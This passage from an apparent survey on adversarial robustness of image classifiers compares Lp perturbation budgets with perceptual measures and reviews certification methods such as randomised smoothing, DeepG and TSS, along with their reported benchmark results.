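‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(copy)‖² + α · max(0, LPIPS − p)

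where Φ gives the generator's internal features, p is the budget and α sets the penalty for exceeding it.

The researchers showed 1,156 artists three pairs of original and altered artworks each, and asked whether they would post the altered versions on their own websites. More than 92% were willing or very willing with a budget of 0.05, as were 32.8% with a budget of 0.2, at which the changes are clearly visible. Some said they would accept lower image quality in return for protection, and more than 80% had already used watermarks or reduced the resolution of their work.

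The survey shows that an LPIPS budget can produce changes that most users accept. It doesn't show that users failed to see those changes, and it can't show that a score of 0.05 always looks the same. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) points out that Glaze's penalty discourages larger scores without ruling them out. The paper ran Glaze on its highest setting and judged its pictures to be no more visibly altered than those from two tools with an L∞ budget of 8/255.

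## Why is Lp distance still in use, and what can be guaranteed without it?

Many researchers know that Lp distance matches human vision poorly but still use it because it makes calculations easy. An attack can find the nearest allowed picture exactly, different teams can test their models on the same set of changes, and mathematicians can prove results about that set. All of this is harder with the alternatives, although proofs now exist for several kinds of change that an Lp budget excludes.

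### Exact projection and shared leaderboards

Whenever projected gradient descent exceeds the budget, it must return to the nearest allowed picture. This is as easy with an L2 budget as with an L∞ budget, because for L2 the software shrinks the whole change in proportion. L1 distance, the sum of the sizes of the changes, takes slightly more work. The software reduces the size of every change by the same amount, stopping at zero, and chooses that amount so that the total fits the budget. If the changes are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 and the budget is 0.5, it subtracts 0.15 from each and gets 0.35, 0.15 and 0.

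*How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* shows why exact projection matters. It caps how far any single value may move in three L1 attacks. With a cap of 0.3, exact projection onto both limits turns the changes above into 0.3, 0.2 and 0, which uses the whole budget. Cutting the finished change down to the cap instead gives 0.3, 0.15 and 0, which leaves a tenth of the budget unused. Attacks that respected both limits at every step succeeded up to 88 percentage points more often than attacks cut down at the end. With LPIPS, software can only approximate the nearest allowed picture, so respecting the budget at every step is harder.

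A fixed budget also makes scores comparable. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by their accuracy under Lp attacks. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* reports that progress there has levelled off in recent years, and argues that a perfect score may be neither achievable nor desirable. Bartoldson and colleagues' results support this argument, because some attacked pictures within the usual budget no longer show the original object.

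### A proof for L2 changes

When an attack fails, a better one may still succeed, but randomised smoothing gives a guarantee against every attack within a certain L2 distance. It builds a new classifier, g, from an existing one, f. To label a picture, g adds random noise to many copies of it, labels each copy with f, and returns the most common label. The noise for each colour value is independent and follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

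Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved exactly how far the guarantee reaches. Suppose f gives noisy copies of x the most common label with probability p_A and the next most common with probability p_B. Then g keeps its answer for every change with an L2 size below

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on a bell curve, as z did in the formula for d′.

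The proof is easiest to follow with two classes, cat and dog. The noisy copies of x form a cloud, and f calls a share p_A of them cats. An attacker who changes x by δ moves the whole cloud by δ. Only p_A is known about f, so Cohen and colleagues look for the classifier with the same p_A that would lose the most "cat" answers when the cloud moves. By an argument similar to the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics, that classifier separates cats from dogs with a flat boundary at right angles to δ.

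The centre of the cloud starts at a distance of σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A) from this boundary, on the cat side, and the attack moves it closer by the length of δ. The probability of "cat" becomes

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ )

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). If even the worst possible classifier still answers "cat" most of the time, so does f.

With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, R is about 1.16. The rotated CIFAR-10 photographs that Sharif and colleagues measured were at least 15.83 from their originals, more than thirteen times as far. More noise would not close this gap. The software has to estimate p_A from a sample, and even if 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the estimate shows with 99.9% confidence only that p_A is above about 0.99993. That gives a radius of 3.8σ. Reaching 15.83 would therefore take a σ above 4, while pixel values run only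 from 0 to 1.

Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger guarantee is possible from the two probabilities alone, and that the guaranteed set is exactly an L2 ball. The set has this shape because the noise spreads equally in every direction, not because of any property of human vision.

The table shows results for ImageNet. Certified accuracy is the share of pictures that g labels correctly, with a guarantee that no change within the stated radius alters the label.

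| L2 radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

As with LipSim, the guarantee is more useful for concentrated changes than for faint ones spread across the picture. For example, a radius of 1 covers a change of 25/255 to each of a hundred values.

### Proofs for rotations

Some changes outside the Lp budget are easy to certify. Shifting an image by up to three whole pixels in each direction produces only 49 pictures, and a model that labels all 49 correctly is provably robust to those shifts of that image. Rotation is harder to certify because there are infinitely many angles, and a model can fail at an angle between two that it gets right.

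Balunović, Baader and colleagues, in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, solved this with a system called DeepG. As a picture turns, each pixel's value follows a curve. DeepG encloses that curve between two straight lines:

- It calculates the pixel's value at a sample of angles and finds the line that fits most closely beneath those points.
- It searches for the largest amount by which the curve could dip below the line between the sampled angles. A limit on how fast the curve can change lets it rule out whole ranges of angles at once.
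- It lowers the line by that amount, so that the line lies below the curve at every angle, and finds an upper line in the same way.

In one example, a pixel in a handwritten digit fades from 0.98 to 0.44 as the angle φ goes from 0.1 to 0.7 radians. The straight line joining these values is 1.07 − 0.9φ. The pixel's actual curve might dip below this line by as much as 0.1, so the line is lowered to 0.97 − 0.9φ. A separate program then checks, layer by layer, that the network gives the right label to every picture whose pixels stay between their lower and upper lines.

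DeepG certified 87.8% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures that its network had labelled correctly, for rotations of up to 10 degrees. An earlier method, which gave each pixel only a fixed minimum and maximum, certified 28.4%. The network labelled 71.2% of the unaltered pictures correctly, so DeepG's guarantee covered about 62.5% of the whole test set. Larger networks took much longer to certify. One with 312,000 neurons took an average of almost nine minutes per picture, for rotations of only two degrees.

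Balunović and colleagues also found Lp training useful when they tried to certify MNIST networks against shifts of up to two pixels, including fractions of a pixel. DeepG certified 20.2% of pictures after L∞ adversarial training, 46.5% after training on randomly shifted digits and 77.0% after both. L∞ training alone left the network almost as easy to fool with shifts as an ordinary one, but it helped with the proof. The space between DeepG's lines contains many slightly noisy pictures that no shift could produce, and the proof can succeed only if the network resists that noise.

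Verification has since become faster. In *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022) built a checker 60 to 42,600 times faster than existing ones, which made it fast enough to use during training. They applied it to a network for autonomous driving. In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) made DeepG up to 526 times faster by replacing its step-by-step searches with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate in parallel. They eventually aim to verify networks that help aircraft find the runway when landing.

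### Smoothing over angles and brightness

*TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) extended randomised smoothing to similar changes. In the simplest case, the software brightens or darkens each copy of the picture by a random amount, instead of adding separate noise to every pixel. Brightening by one amount and then by another is the same as brightening once by their sum, so Cohen and colleagues' proof works with the amount of brightening in place of the L2 distance.

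Suppose the random brightening has a standard deviation of 0.2 and p_A is again 0.99. The classifier is then provably robust to brightening by up to 0.46, if the software doesn't cut pixel values off at 0 and 1. For a CIFAR-10 picture, that is an L2 distance of about 25.8, more than twenty times the radius from pixel noise. But the guarantee covers only uniform brightening, not other pictures at the same distance.

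Rotations don't combine exactly, because each one blends neighbouring pixels. Two turns of five degrees give a slightly different picture from one turn of ten. Li and colleagues therefore go back to L2 distance. They rotate the picture to several hundred closely spaced angles and use pixel noise to certify a small L2 ball around each result. The balls cover every angle if each possible rotated picture is within the balls' radius of its nearest sample. Although L2 distance is a poor measure of a 30-degree rotation, it works well for the small change between neighbouring sampled angles.

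The table gives their ImageNet results as percentages of 500 test pictures. The certified figures are minimums, each holding with 99.9% confidence. The figures under attack are maximums, because a better attack could lower them.

| Change allowed | Certified | Smoothed network under attack | Ordinary network under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, up to 40% either way | 70.0 | 70.4 | 18.4 |
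| Shift of up to 100 pixels | 50.0 | 69.2 | 46.2 |
| Rotation of up to 30 degrees | 30.4 | 37.8 | 37.0 |
| Resizing by up to 30% | 26.4 | 36.4 | 49.8 |

Smoothing greatly improved robustness to brightness changes. Under attack, the smoothed network did less than one point better than the ordinary one on rotation and 13 points worse on resizing, so for resizing a developer would give up measured accuracy in exchange for a proof. The rotation proof also applies to pictures that are black outside a central circle.

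On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues certified 63.6% of pictures for rotations of up to 30 degrees, compared with 10.6% for DeepG. However, their guarantee has a small chance of being wrong and applies only to a smoothed version of the network, whereas DeepG's is certain and applies to the network itself.

All these proofs cover only specified kinds of change, so they may not cover a picture that an attacker has both rotated and slightly bent. Li and colleagues partly address this by certifying against rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with brightness changes of up to 20% and any L2 change of up to 0.05, which lowered certified accuracy on ImageNet from 30.4% to 26.6%. Other researchers have certified networks against smooth bends.

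### Moving brightness around the picture

Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to rearrange one picture's brightness into another's. It accounts for movement without needing a list of transformations. If the total brightness is set to 1, moving a tenth of it by one pixel gives a distance of 0.1.

Eric Wong, Frank Schmidt and Zico Kolter built an attack for the Wasserstein distance in 2019. Finding the nearest picture within a Wasserstein limit is a difficult optimisation problem, so they used a fast approximation. Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi then proved a guarantee. They describe a change as brightness flowing between neighbouring pixels and measure its size by the total flow, which is an L1 distance. Adding random noise to the flows therefore gives a guarantee in much the same way as adding noise to pixels does.

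Wasserstein distance fits human judgement poorly in Sen and colleagues' experiment, and the striped picture shows one reason. Shifting the stripes sideways by one pixel moves all the brightness by one pixel, which gives a distance of 1. Turning the picture plain grey moves only half of each white stripe's brightness into the black stripe beside it, which gives a distance of 0.5. By Wasserstein distance, the grey picture is therefore twice as close to the original as the shifted one, as it is by L2 distance.

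### Training against several threat models at once

A defender could train a model on pixel changes, rotations and colour shifts together. Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh proved in 2019 that this can be impossible to do well, even for two Lp distances. Their proof uses artificial data with two labels, +1 and −1. Each input contains one strong number, which usually equals the label, and many weak numbers. The weak numbers vary randomly but average +η for one label and −η for the other, where η is small.

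An attacker with an L1 budget of 2 can reverse the strong number. An attacker with an L∞ budget of 2η can't do that, but can shift every weak number until its average matches the other label. If the L∞ attacker alters an input labelled +1, the strong number is still usually +1, but the weak numbers now average −η. If the L1 attacker alters an input labelled −1, the strong number is now usually +1, and the weak numbers still average −η. The two kinds of altered input are statistically identical but have opposite labels, so a classifier can get one kind right only as often as it gets the other wrong. Its average accuracy under the two attacks therefore can't exceed 50%.

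Real photographs may not behave like this, but a CIFAR-10 experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues shows signs of a similar conflict. Training on the worst of four attacks cut accuracy under L∞ changes from 49.0% to 25.7%.

Models also specialise within a single norm. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (Hou and Liu, 2026) trained CIFAR-10 networks at different L∞ budgets and attacked each one at every budget. The table gives accuracy (%).

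| Training budget | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1 | 57.9 | 8.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 1/255 | 93.1 | 86.8 | 76.8 | 51.0 | 20.5 |
| 2/255 | 91.1 | 85.8 | 79.3 | 61.4 | 28.7 |
| 8/255 | 84.1 | 80.3 | 75.8 | 65.7 | 43.1 |
| All, with the budget as an input | 93.9 | 87.5 | 80.5 | 66.4 | 45.2 |

The last row shows their proposed fix, a single network that takes the expected budget as an extra input and adjusts the strength of its internal features to match. This adds only 4.6% more parameters. Here the network does slightly better under attack than the specialised networks, but it is about one point less accurate on unaltered pictures than the network trained without attacks. The method did less well when applied to a larger network on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, where it kept 21.8% accuracy at a budget of 8/255, compared with 39.6%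 for the specialised network. A defender also rarely knows an attacker's budget in advance, although Hou and Liu report that the network still works well when its input doesn't match the actual attack.

### Judging a change by its direction

Projected displacement, the measure proposed in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, keeps some of the convenience of Lp distance while treating some directions as more dangerous than others. For a picture x, it takes 50 training pictures from each of the other classes. The direction from x to each of these pictures is unsafe, because moving far enough along it changes the right label. The threat of a change δ is

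d(x, δ) = the largest value, over all these pictures x̃, of max(δ · u, 0) / (½ · ‖x̃ − x‖₂)

where u is the direction from x to x̃, and δ · u is how far δ moves the picture that way. A change that goes halfway to a picture of another class scores at least 1.

Suppose one of these pictures is at an L2 distance of 100. A change of length 60 straight towards it scores 60/50, or 1.2. A change of the same length scores 0.6 if it is at an angle of 60 degrees, and zero if it is at a right angle or points away. Random noise scores low because it is almost at right angles to any particular direction. In a picture 224 pixels wide, noise with an L2 length of 100 typically moves the picture about 0.26 towards any one of the other pictures.

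The allowed changes form a convex set with flat sides, so software can find the nearest allowed picture exactly. Shrinking a change until it is allowed also works and is faster.

The researchers tested projected displacement on ImageNet with 30 types of distortion, such as noise, blur and fog, at five strengths each. They compared these distortions with replacing the picture with one from another class. Many distortions were as large in L∞ distance as the replacements, so no L∞ limit could separate the two groups. A limit on projected displacement allowed most distortions and excluded the replacements. So did a limit on DreamSim, which needs large pretrained models and human judgements.

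However, replacing the whole picture is an easy case. Tramèr and colleagues turned a hermit crab into a strawberry with an L2 change of 22. Two ImageNet pictures are typically about 130 apart, so a change of 22 scores at most 22/65, or about 0.34, against a picture at that distance. Projected displacement with a limit of 1 would therefore probably allow this change. A version that counts only changes inside the main object's outline may do better, but it needs a program to find that outline.

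The results for robust models are harder to interpret. Under L∞ attacks of 16/255, six ImageNet models kept between 4% and 25% accuracy, compared with 13% to 32% when the changes also had to satisfy a limit on projected displacement. Adding a second limit cannot lower a model's true accuracy. The attack searched within the L∞ budget first and applied the new limit afterwards, a shortcut that made the L1 attacks described earlier much weaker. An attack designed for both limits might find more failures.

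### Do attackers need small changes?

Gilmer and colleagues found no compelling real case in which an attacker had to make strictly undetectable changes. Borji agrees and adds that mistakes caused by visible changes matter just as much and may be more common. He suspects that small changes fascinate researchers because it feels wrong for a model to fail when the scene has hardly changed. He also argues that the perturbation budget has kept researchers working on existing types of network when they should be looking for different ones.

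The best defence of Lp tests is that a realistic attacker can make small changes as well as large ones. If a model fails when every pixel changes by 1/255, it also fails under any broader rule that allows such changes. Passing an Lp test is therefore a minimum requirement for a robust model. *RAID* treats its own test of AI-image detectors as a minimum too. A detector that fails on its images is not robust, but one that passes may still be vulnerable to an attack designed for that detector.

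This argument holds only while the budget is small enough to preserve the label, and it supports using Lp distance to test models rather than to train them. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy in Mądry and colleagues' experiment, and on MNIST it made a network more vulnerable to rotations and shifts. A developer who trains a model only to pass the minimal test can make it worse at handling the changes an attacker is more likely to use.

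Borji would replace the single budget with a curve showing how accuracy falls as a change grows, like the curves vision scientists use for human observers. Hou and Liu's table comes close to such a curve for L∞ changes. A curve covering all label-preserving changes would be harder to draw, because these changes have no common measure of size and someone has to decide when the label has changed.

In a 2025 paper about attacks on language models, Javier Rando and colleagues argued that researchers had made slow progress even on defending against small image changes, a simple and precisely defined problem. With language models, it is often unclear what counts as a successful attack, which makes defences harder to build and compare. A precise but imperfect distance at least lets one team show that another team's defence has failed. That is a good reason to keep using Lp tests to compare methods,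 but it is not a reason to think that a model that passes them is secure.

### What recent papers report

Recent papers tend to state an Lp budget as a rule of the experiment and describe appearance separately. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* shows why readers can infer little about how a picture looks from the budget alone. Its ImageNet attacks had an L1 budget of 20, enough to move 20 colour values across their full range or 1,275 values by 4/255 each. In one test, capping each change at 4/255 reduced the attack's success rate only from 89% to 85%, while the largest change in a typical image fell by 97%. The paper therefore reports the largest change and how widely the changes are spread, alongside LPIPS and DISTS scores.

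*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* saves each altered picture in 8-bit form and tests the model again on the saved file, so its attack can't rely on changes that rounding would remove. *RAID* has released the 216,000 altered pictures it made with its three L∞ budgets, along with the 24,000 originals. Other researchers can use them to test whether people notice the changes at each budget.
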